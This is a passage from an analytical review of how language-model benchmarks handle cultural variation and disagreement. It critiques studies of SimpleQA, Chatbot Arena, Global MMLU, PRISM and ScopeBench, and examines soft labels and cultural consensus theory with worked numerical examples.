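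The 42% depends on how signal and noise are defined. The "signal" is the difference between models, not between countries, so a question on which all the models nearly agree can have a high ratio even if each model is fairly steady. Adding the two kinds of noise is also a cautious choice. If repeated runs vary by 0.3 and prompts by 0.8, the sum is 1.1, whereas the usual formula for independent sources of error gives 0.85. With a signal of 1, the first result fails the test and the second passes. Nguyen and Ahmad also say that they tested reliability, meaning whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. A model could give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting a culture.

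The refusals may be their most relevant finding about disagreement. One version of Llama refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map because their answers were incomplete. A developer who dropped the questions instead would remove some of the subjects on which people and countries differ most.

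### Ninety societies, half the difference

Many of these difficulties come from asking a model for its own views and then assigning it a nationality based on its answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) addresses a simpler question, whether models can predict what people in a given society think. The human data came from a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

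The models made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied between societies about half as much as the survey averages did (43% to 49% as much, or 47% to 54% after correcting for chance variation in the survey). The team first noticed this with GPT-5, then publicly registered a prediction that the other three models would show it before testing them.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey averages, where 1 is a perfect match. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' argument that online text records the customs people thought worth mentioning.

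Asking in the local language helped somewhat, but every model still underestimated the differences. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match.

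These results are more robust than those from the opinion tests, because changing the question or the rating scale did not remove the underestimate in any model. The failure is also specific to comparing societies, since the same research group had found that models estimate everyday norms within the United States more accurately than most people do.

But the study depends on country averages, which McSweeney and the anthropologists distrust. On average 70% of the participants in a society were students, and half of the averages were based on 54 ratings or fewer. Averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone surveyed, and on three questions about values the samples broadly agreed with representative surveys. But neither comparison shows how a 60-year-old farmer in Algeria would rate flirting at a funeral. If students around the world are more alike than their elders,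 the true differences between societies are larger than the survey measured, and the models underestimate them by more than the study found.

This finding is some of the best evidence that models flatten cultural differences, but a critic who rejects national averages altogether cannot use it. It also supports only part of the critics' case. A model that places the Algerian and Saudi averages too close together has underestimated the difference between two countries, but it may be right or wrong about how much Algerians disagree with one another. Eriksson and colleagues asked for one average per scenario, so their results don't show whether models can estimate disagreement within a country. The survey collected individual ratings, so researchers could ask models to estimate, for the same 150 scenarios, how many people in each society would give each rating.

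## Tests that do not mention culture: SimpleQA, Chatbot Arena and MMLU

GlobalOpinionQA and the tests based on Hofstede's dimensions compare named countries, while some of the best-known general tests do not. SimpleQA measures factual accuracy, MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. If benchmarks create an illusion of neutrality, it should be easiest to find in these general tests, because a score for "factuality" gives readers no reason to ask whose facts it covers.

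### One indisputable answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with "a single, indisputable answer". One paid trainer wrote each question, answered it and linked to a source. Another trainer answered it without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that the answer was indisputable, and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong.

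This filter keeps only questions on which two trainers agree. If sources split 60/40 between two dates and each trainer used one source at random, the trainers would agree 52% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases both would give the less common date. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, Wei and colleagues found a few remaining disputes. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The team counted such cases as faults in the data.

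A model that reported the conflict over Nixon would get no credit, because an answer that contradicts the key is marked incorrect even if the model hedges. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version from Google, removed questions whose sources pointed to different answers. SimpleQA therefore loses disagreement, but its developers openly chose to exclude disputed facts, and most of the losses probably concern dates and names rather than customs.

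The main limitation Wei and colleagues name is that accuracy on short questions may not predict accuracy in long answers. They do not list language or region as one, although all the questions are in English and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of them.

### Auditing all 4,326 questions

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audits SimpleQA using ideas from culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition concerned with whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents. It scores each question from 0 to 2 on six possible faults, so the worst total is 12.

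| Fault | Questions with a score of 1 or 2 | Agreement between two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Western point of reference | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| Evidence mainly or only in English | 100% | 0.57 |
| Single indisputable truth | 24.0% | 0.94 |
| Individuals as the main actors | 6.7% | −0.24 |
| Global South absent or seen through a colonial lens | 7.9% | −0.40 |
| Oral or community knowledge excluded | 12.9% | 0.76 |

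A program produced the scores. To check the rubric, one author and a volunteer research assistant scored 52 questions, about 1% of the total. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha after they discussed the questions they disputed. On two of the six faults, they still agreed less than expected by chance.

The audit's central finding is that every SimpleQA question "requires English-language archival verification". However, every question scored 1 on the audit's rubric, which means that the evidence is mainly in English but alternatives exist. Questions that only English sources can answer score 2. The human raters cannot both have given all their questions a 1, because alpha is undefined when the scores never vary. The count of sources is also doubtful. Zahra and colleagues report that 39.6% of the links lead to English Wikipedia, 59.4% to other English-language sources, and 1.0% to Wikipedia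 in other languages. Those shares add up to 100%, so they leave out other non-English sites, such as a Colombian town's own website. SimpleQA clearly relies heavily on English sources, but the audit does not establish that every question depends on them.

The program also departed from the rubric. Every SimpleQA question has exactly one accepted answer, so every question should score 2 for "single truth", but only 5.5% did. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that the program's scores are probably too low. The average total of 1.78 is therefore hard to interpret.

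More fundamentally, the rubric can penalise questions that would widen coverage. A question about when a Pakistani politician became Speaker of the National Assembly received one of the worst totals, 7. A question about a university campus in Lagos scored 6, while questions about video games averaged 1.28. A developer could therefore improve SimpleQA's score by removing questions about Pakistan and Nigeria and adding more about video games.

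To show that the rubric could also give good scores, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. These averaged 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. This is weak evidence because the same team designed the questions and the rubric. Also, 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap comes from the fault concerning English evidence, where every SimpleQA question got a 1 and every new question a 0. On the other five faults together, SimpleQA averaged 0.78 and the new questions 0.64. The team acknowledges that a comparison with an independent benchmark is needed. It reports no model scores on the 50 questions, so it is unknown whether using them would change which models look best.

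### The Colombian founding dates

The audit's finding about Colombia is more reliable because it needs only a count. SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them, or 2.70% of the whole test, are about when a municipality was founded. Countries in the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia) appear in 362 questions, or 8.4% of the test, but only 234, or 5.4%, without Colombia. Colombia therefore accounts for more than a third of the apparent coverage of the Global South, and nearly all of its questions draw on one kind of official record.

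Zahra and colleagues attribute the cluster to a single contributor's interest in founding dates. Haas and colleagues, who had counted 119 such questions a year earlier, also suspected a single person but pointed out that OpenAI had released no identifiers for the question writers. Zahra and colleagues do not explain how they traced the questions to one person without identifiers. One trainer may well have written them all, but perhaps less out of interest in Colombia than because such questions were a quick way to earn pay.

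The cluster has little effect on scores. When Haas and colleagues removed repeated sources and very similar questions, which made up 38% of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.1% to 54.4%. They later balanced the remaining questions by topic and type of answer, but not by country or language.

### True answers to a narrow set of questions

A defender of SimpleQA can reply that a founding date is true in every country. Tipacoque became a Colombian municipality on 28 November 1968, and someone in Tokyo has no more reason to dispute this than someone in Tipacoque. Zahra and colleagues object that such questions leave out the histories of places before they became municipalities. They do, but that omission does not make the date wrong. The wording matters a little, since "founded" can suggest that nobody lived there before, while "became a municipality" does not.

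The reply separates two kinds of bias. Answer bias occurs when the answer key rejects an answer that informed people have good reason to give, such as when "the sons" is the only answer counted as correct for a question about last rites. Selection bias occurs when every answer in the key is right but the questions favour some places or kinds of knowledge. Critics can demonstrate answer bias by asking people whether they dispute the key. To prove that selection bias matters, they need to show that a different set of questions would change the results.

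For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept SimpleQA's format of one short, verifiable answer, but had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources. They found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in languages other than English. Developers can therefore use the one-answer format without relying on English, because other languages have plenty of facts that fit it.

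The choice of questions also changed the rankings. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from second on SimpleQA to eighth on MSQA, while a version of GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.4 out of 100 on MSQA's English questions and 11.3 on the Chinese ones, though scores are not strictly comparable between languages because some sets of questions were easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on MSQA but also graded the answers, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. Between SimpleQA and an earlier national version, *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), ByteDance's Doubao rose from 12th to second and GPT-4 fell from third to ninth, though OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both tests.

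The difference remains when models can search the web. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search. On MSQA, search raised the scores of two models by four to five points and did not help a third model. The two studies used different models and search systems, but the contrast suggests that many local facts are hard to find as well as to remember.

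Adding local facts to a benchmark widens its selection but does not account for disagreement about what those facts mean, so local questions can still have answer bias. In *KoSimpleQA*, a test of Korean cultural knowledge, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) considered a question about what the white background of the South Korean flag symbolises. It had three possible answers (brightness, purity and national spirit), and they required all three to remove the ambiguity. A Korean who thinks the white symbolises only purity would be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MSQA also cannot test how models handle disagreement among cultural interpretations.

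### Who votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes instead of an answer key. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Any bias therefore has to come from who takes part, what they ask and what they prefer.

Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older public collection from the platform. English accounted for 76.3% of them, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

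An imbalance this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of English comparisons but only 30% of comparisons in other languages. If 76.3% of all comparisons are in English, A wins 53% overall and ranks higher, but if 25.9% are in English, A wins 38% and ranks lower.

The audit examined prompts, not votes, so it does not show whether anything like this happened or support the conclusion that Arena ranks what "English-speaking early adopters prefer". A prompt's language is also only a rough guide to who wrote it, since someone in Lagos or Delhi may write in English by habit or because models answer best in it. The rubric did not help, because it gave all 600 prompts a 1 for relying on English evidence, including the 142 that were not in English. Some prompts, such as a request for help with a poem, have no source to check.

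### American law in Swahili

MMLU is a set of exam questions written in English, which developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators reviewed each question and judged whether it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. By majority vote, 792 questions (28%) did. One is about a warranty under the sales rules of the American Uniform Commercial Code, so answering it in Swahili would still require knowledge of American commercial law.

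Of the questions tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those tied to a single culture, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African. Nearly three-quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States.

The 28% depends on a broad definition of cultural knowledge. Annotators were instructed to count philosophy, logical fallacies and imperial units as cultural, though logical fallacies don't vary by country. The sample also gave every subject equal weight, while MMLU has far more questions on some subjects than others. For *MuBench* (2025), another multilingual test, GPT-4o flagged many more questions as culturally sensitive than human experts did. The developers deleted everything it flagged, which made the test less American without adding knowledge from anywhere else.

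Singh, Romanou and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the culture-dependent questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the one for the full sample. On average, each language had 5.7 changes of rank on the culture-dependent questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference is expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample and so largely determine its ranking. Humanities also supply 56% of the culture-dependent questions, while science, technology and mathematics supply 45% of the rest. A model might therefore fall in the ranking because it is better at mathematics than at history. Large models also changed rank much less than mid-sized ones. Comparing questions on American law with equally hard questions on Indian law would be a better test of whether the choice of country matters. For now, *Global MMLU* is strong evidence of selection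 bias, but weaker evidence than MSQA that this bias affects rankings.

One MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, explicitly asks models to judge behaviour by "moral standards in the US". Anyone who reads the questions can see this standpoint, but it isn't visible in the total MMLU score. The test can therefore look neutral when developers combine the subjects into one score.

### Polite emails and typical birds

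Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that every choice in an evaluation, including the task, the language, the scoring rule and the style of conversation, can carry cultural assumptions. For example, a Korean email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A test that rewards brevity could mark this down, although many Koreans would consider it good manners. This would be answer bias in a test where few people would look for it.

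Rating scales can cause similar trouble. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If developers compared average ratings from these countries, they could mistake a difference in how people use the scale for a difference in satisfaction.

*Culture is Everywhere* is a position paper with no new data, so its examples show how a test could mislead but not how often tests do. Its argument is also much stronger for emails than for arithmetic. And a benchmark that required the Korean greeting could create a new problem, since some younger Koreans may find it stuffy. Oh and colleagues recognise this danger in their gun control example, where calling an emphasis on individual liberty the American view leaves out Americans who put public safety first.

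Tests of human-like thinking are more exposed to answer bias than tests of facts. For example, researchers might ask a model how typical a robin is of birds and compare its rating with people's. The "correct" rating is whatever the participants said, so different participants could produce a different answer key. *Position: Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, objects that these participants typically come from narrow, Western populations. It argues that culture shapes how people think as well as what they think about, and that researchers should not expect a model trained on text from around the world to match one population. It adds that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers, and that studies using these benchmarks contradict one another.

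*Theory Trace Card* (2026) extends the objection to tests of social and moral ability. A benchmark that defines morality as avoiding harm to other people leaves out judgements based on honour or sanctity, which are central in many societies. Researchers could still use such tests if they described the results more narrowly. It is meaningful to find that a model's answers are similar to the ratings of American students, but calling them "human-like" requires evidence from many more kinds of people.

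### How laboratories describe the scores

Google DeepMind's *Evals* page presents SimpleQA Verified as a way of "reliably evaluating" models on "short-form factuality and parametric knowledge". Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall without looking anything up, so the description limits the claim to short answers from memory. But "factuality" is still a broad name for questions drawn largely from English-language sources. Established encyclopedias are common among those sources, which Haas and colleagues regard as a sign of quality and Zahra and colleagues regard as narrowness. Both have a point, since encyclopedias are useful for checking facts such as dates but don't represent the range of what people know.

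The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists "multi-lingual performance" among the abilities tested. That phrase could describe a translated American exam or a test written from local sources, and the two can rank models differently. Readers have to follow a link to a separate page on methods to find out which kind of test was used.

The critics sometimes overstate their case. Zahra and colleagues write that developers present benchmarks as neutral instruments, but they also acknowledge that OpenAI is clear about SimpleQA's narrow scope. They warn about schools and governments choosing AI systems based on these scores, but identify none that have. Researchers could help settle the matter by showing school officials in Colombia a model's SimpleQA score, telling half of them what the questions cover, and asking both groups how well they expect the model to answer their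 pupils' questions.

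## Recording disagreement: soft labels and cultural consensus theory

Most of the benchmarks described so far reduced several people's answers to one. Researchers can instead keep all the answers and score models numerically on how well they predict them. Since 1986 anthropologists have also had a statistical test of whether a group shares one set of answers. With these methods, researchers can answer much of the objection that counting erases disagreement, as long as nobody has filtered out the disagreement beforehand.

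### Scoring a model against a split vote

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. If three of five annotators say that sons should perform a parent's last rites and two say sons and daughters alike, the soft label is 0.6 for "the sons" and 0.4 for "sons and daughters alike". The model has to predict those shares, and a simple way to score it is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 is off by 0.1 on each answer, so its distance is 0.2. A model that puts everything on "the sons" has a distance of 0.8. If the benchmark kept only the majority answer as its gold label, both models would be marked correct, because both rate "the sons" as the most likely answer.

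A soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate of what a population thinks. Suppose Indians split exactly 60/40 on a question and a model predicts that split. Its average distance from the soft labels of random five-person panels will be 0.33, because most panels will not match the population's split. A model that predicts 50/50 for every question will average 0.40 on the same item, which is hardly worse. With 100 annotators per panel, the averages are about 0.08 and 0.20, so the first model is clearly closer. Adding annotators therefore makes a soft label a better record of the minority's view, which a single gold label would omit.

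Even an accurate soft label can hide who disagrees with whom. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of two equally large groups. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so the overall split is 50/50. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall split perfectly. To detect this error, researchers need each person's answer and some information about that person.

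### Predicting individual annotators

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third and latest round of the Learning with Disagreements competition. Fifteen teams each submitted predictions for up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None of the datasets is about customs, so the results bear on the methods and not on any culture. Teams could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's answer, or both.

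The organisers used the Manhattan distance for irony but needed another measure for rating scales, where some mistakes are worse than others. In one item, four annotators used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the annotators' ratings. A system that predicted 0 for everyone would be off by 3.25 points on average, even though 0 might look like a sensible compromise.

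On irony, the winning team's predictions had an average distance of 0.42, against 0.52 for a baseline that always predicted the most common soft label. Since a typical item had about five annotators, some of the remaining error was probably unavoidable. Individual annotators' answers were harder to predict. The winner got 28.9% of them wrong, against 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common answer.

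The most useful information about annotators was their earlier answers. The winning team made large gains by showing its language model each annotator's earlier answers, and found that adding demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, though, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. On the two datasets where annotators had explained their answers, the explanations helped too. But all the annotators in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well any system would predict the answers of new annotators.

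### Disagreement within regions and between them

Developers who group annotators by country or region usually assume that people agree more within these groups than across them. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected data that can test this assumption. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to each rate how offensive 40 English-language social media comments were. At least three people from every region rated each of the dataset's 4,554 comments.

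On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between people in a region and people elsewhere ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. The largest gap was in Sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people outside it. Davani and colleagues express this gap as a ratio of 1.36 and describe substantial regional variation. People agreed significantly more with their own region in six of the eight cases, but the difference was so small that two people from the same region disagreed almost as much as two people from different ones.

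Agreement was low partly because the researchers deliberately chose comments likely to divide raters. They drew half of the comments mainly from those that had divided earlier raters, and chose another 40% for mentioning a gender, sexual orientation or religion. This doesn't explain why agreement was so similar within and between regions, since everyone rated comments from the same pool. Recruitment might explain some of that similarity, because all the participants reported reading English well, and Egyptians and Chinese people who do so may resemble each other more than they resemble many of their compatriots.

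The paper's examples of regional disagreement are weaker evidence than they look. In one, most raters in four regions found a comment about transgender athletes offensive and most in the other four did not. But a region's majority could come from a panel of only three raters. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the regions would still split four to four 27% of the time with panels of three. A search through thousands of comments could therefore turn up many such splits even if the regions did not differ. A soft label based on all 24 or more ratings would describe such a comment better than eight regional majorities.

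Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about moral values and sorted them into six groups by their answers. Agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than in any region, but in another it was 0.07. Shared values therefore predicted agreement better than geography for some people and worse for others.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement over what chatbots should say. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, answered questions about themselves and their values, then had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "terrible"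 to "perfect".

People's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Model rankings also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were very noisy.

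In the American sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another reply. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the whole American sample slightly better but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panels.

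PRISM also offers some evidence on whether Chatbot Arena's rankings depend on who votes and what they ask. With the same ranking method, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and some open models did better. But both the people and the topics were different, since Arena users ask for more help with tasks such as coding. The comparison therefore cannot show how much each difference affected the rankings.

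Neither dataset is a cultural benchmark in the usual sense. PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so most questions have too few ratings for a soft label. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. PRISM's main advantage is that each rating comes with an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. Other researchers can therefore regroup the ratings by religion, age or birthplace, which they can't do with a list of gold labels.

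### Publishing the votes after the filter

Releasing annotators' votes does little good if the disputed items have already been removed. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) shows how this can happen. It tests whether models can distinguish norms that apply to everyone from those that belong to a particular culture. It labels the ban on torture "universal", for example, and the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice "specific". It releases all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms, along with soft labels.

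The annotators were unanimous on 97.44% of these norms and split two to one on the other 85. But they had seen the proposed label before they voted and only had to say whether they agreed with it and why, which encourages the easy confirmation that Munir and colleagues warned about. The researchers had also removed 1,022 of the original 4,345 candidates because fewer than two annotators accepted the label, so the published votes cover only the norms that remained.

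Most annotators rejected the label on each of the removed norms, because three people who must each agree or disagree always produce a majority. Liang and colleagues describe these norms as ambiguous cases that the annotators could not resolve, but few can have been norms that annotators were equally likely to accept or reject. If they had been, about as many similar norms would have passed by chance, three-quarters of them on a two-to-one vote. That would have left several hundred split votes among the norms that passed, instead of 85. Most of the removed norms may have had the wrong label, although the researchers found that the borderline ones often concerned hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food. Publishing the votes on the 1,022 removed norms would show how many were in dispute.

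A separate check gives a better idea of how much people disagree. Two other annotators labelled 100 of the surviving norms without seeing the labels, and their agreement was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Half the norms were universal and half specific, so they must have disagreed on about 11 of them. In the published votes, two randomly chosen annotators disagree on only 1.7% of norms. Some of the difference may come from ignorance, since two people cannot know the customs of 49 countries at first hand. Still, a researcher who used the published soft labels to study disagreement would mostly be studying the disagreement that the procedure had not removed.

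### Does the group share one answer key?

Soft labels record how people divide on each question separately. They don't show whether the same people agree with each other across questions, which could mean that a group has two sets of customs rather than just a few careless members. Researchers can look for such patterns using cultural consensus theory, which comes from anthropology.

Cultural consensus theory began with the problem that an ethnographer who asks villagers about medicinal plants may know neither the right answers nor how much each villager knows. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the villagers' answers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

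Cultural consensus theory relies on the fact that people who know an answer will agree, while people who guess will agree only by luck. Suppose Ana knows 90% of the answers, Ben 80% and Carla 70%. After a correction for lucky guesses, the agreement between Ana and Ben should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For Ana and Carla it should be 0.63, and for Ben and Carla 0.56. An ethnographer who has only these three figures can work out how much each person knows. For Ana, multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, and the square root of that is 0.9.

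A person's competence is the estimated share of the answers they know. The ethnographer then recovers the answer key with a vote that gives more weight to competent people. According to *Culture as Consensus*, as few as four informants can produce good results in familiar subjects.

All this assumes that the group shares one answer key. To check, researchers record how much each pair of people agrees in a table called an agreement matrix. They then calculate the first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of the agreement as possible, and the second factor, which accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much it accounts for. By the usual rule of thumb, a group shares one key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody has a negative score, or loading, on the first factor.

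Suppose six people belong to two camps of three. Agreement is 0.8 between any two members of the same camp and b between members of different camps. The agreement matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3b for the pattern in which all six people lean the same way, and 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 3b for the pattern in which the camps lean in opposite directions. The other four eigenvalues are only 0.2 each.

| Agreement between camps (b) | Eigenvalue of what all six share | Eigenvalue of the split | Larger divided by smaller | Result |
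|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 9.4 | One consensus |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | No single consensus |
| −0.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | No single consensus, and the first factor is the split |

Agreement on ratings is often measured as a correlation, which can be negative. A value of −0.2 means that one camp tends to give high ratings where the other gives low ones.

This test could improve on the consensus filters in cultural benchmarks. CulturalBench's four-of-five rule applies to each question separately, so two dissenters count the same whether they misread the question or belong to a community with its own customs. Consensus analysis can detect when the same two people dissent together on many questions. INDICA would suit this analysis because the same 25 people answered every question. The analysis could show whether they divide along the five regions, without anyone assuming beforehand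 that they do.

The rule of thumb is fairly lenient, however. The six people in the example pass whenever agreement between the camps is above about 0.43, so people who differ a good deal can still count as having one culture. The rule also works badly for small minorities. If five people are in one camp and one is in the other, with agreement of 0.2 between the camps, the eigenvalues are 4.3 and 0.9 and the group passes easily. The five get competence scores of 0.91 and the sixth gets 0.28. On a quiz about plants, one could reasonably conclude that the sixth person knows less, but on questions about last rites, a woman who knows the custom perfectly well and thinks it unjust would get the same low score.

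Anthropologists have argued over both parts of the method. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose another way to judge whether a group has a single culture. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* examines whether some people really agree more with a cultural truth than others do, since differences in their scores could be due to chance.

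### Applying the test to language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to study disagreement within countries, which is lost when comparisons such as GlobalOpinionQA average each country's answers. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries and used an index of ethnic diversity to class Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands as single-culture, and Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States as multi-culture. They then asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 rows of model answers per country.

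For each of 12 domains, they estimated one consensus for the people and another for the models, then measured how often the two consensus answers matched after rounding. They also compared the share of variance the first factor explained in each group, treating a higher share as stronger consensus. A positive difference in the table below means the first factor explained a larger share for the models than for the people.

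| Pattern | Example | Consensus answers that matched | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inflation: models find the human answer but agree on it too strongly | Corruption, single-culture | 88% | +0.12 |
| | Corruption, multi-culture | 80% | +0.23 |
| Heterogeneity gap: models agree with one another but miss the human answer | Science and technology, single-culture | 48% | +0.15 |
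| | Science and technology, multi-culture | 36% | +0.20 |
| Consensus gap: models agree less than people do | Happiness and well-being, single-culture | 36% | −0.31 |

The patterns are useful for thinking about how models can go wrong, because a model can give the typical answer and still misjudge how many people share it. But the way Pothugunta and Lalor measured them has several problems.

First, they take the absolute value of each person's loading on the first factor, which discards the minus signs. In the example with agreement of −0.2 between camps, three people have loadings of +0.41 and three have −0.41. The opposite signs show that the factor describes a split. Without the minus signs, all six loadings are 0.41, and after scaling everyone gets a competence score of 1. The consensus answer is then a plain average of the two camps. If one camp answers 2 on a ten-point scale and the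 other answers 9, the consensus answer is 5.5, which nobody gave.

The variance explained does not reveal the problem either, because a high figure can mean that people agree or that they are polarised. In the example, the first factor explains 3.2 out of 6, or 53%, whether agreement between the camps is 0.2 or −0.2. Pothugunta and Lalor mention that a low ratio between the first two eigenvalues indicates a lack of consensus, but they do not report the ratios, so readers cannot tell from the paper which of the human groups had a single consensus for the models to match. They have released their code, so others could calculate the ratios and restore the signs.

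The domains are also very short. The corruption, science and well-being domains, which supply the main example of each pattern, have five questions each. *N of questions* quotes advice from Susan Weller, one of the theory's founders, to use at least 20. When correlations are calculated over five questions, the first factor must explain at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random. The corruption questions have four possible answers and the science questions have ten, so an exact match is much easier on corruption. That alone could make models look better informed about corruption than about science.

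The well-being questions probably should not be in the analysis. They ask how often people or their families have gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. The answers are facts about particular households, so a country has no shared answer key for them. Under consensus theory, a family that often went hungry in a rich country would get a low competence score even though it answered correctly. The "consensus gap" in this domain may reflect only differences between the models' estimates of how poor a typical household was.

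### Sixty rows that are not sixty people

The 60 rows of model answers are not comparable to answers from 60 people, because they come from only ten models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, and the six prompts given to each model differed mainly in wording. Six answers from one model will usually be more alike than answers from six strangers, which makes the models' consensus look stronger.

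More importantly, the people and the models had different tasks. A Japanese respondent answered for herself, while most of the prompts asked a model how "someone from Japan" would answer. Sixty well-informed Japanese people who tried to predict a typical answer would probably also agree with each other more than 60 who gave their own opinions. Consensus inflation could therefore appear even if the models accurately represented how divided Japan was.

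Pothugunta and Lalor repeated their analysis for each prompt and each model separately, and found that the domain still mattered most. This makes it less likely that one odd prompt or model produced the patterns, but it doesn't make the tasks comparable. For a fairer test, researchers could ask people what most of their compatriots think, as PACT did, and compare those answers with the models' predictions. They could also ask a model what share of Japanese people would choose each answer, and score the reply against a soft label from the survey.

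### What the votes are about

An anthropologist could accept all these repairs and still object that a share of votes doesn't show what people are disagreeing about. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), a study of conversations in which people seem to agree but do not, classifies 116 hidden disagreements that participants in real meetings had confirmed. Only 18.1% concerned the definition of a term. Most of the others concerned the criteria people were using, the cases they had in mind, what they took for granted, or how to go about something. Similar misunderstandings could easily arise in a survey about customs, though these came from meetings.

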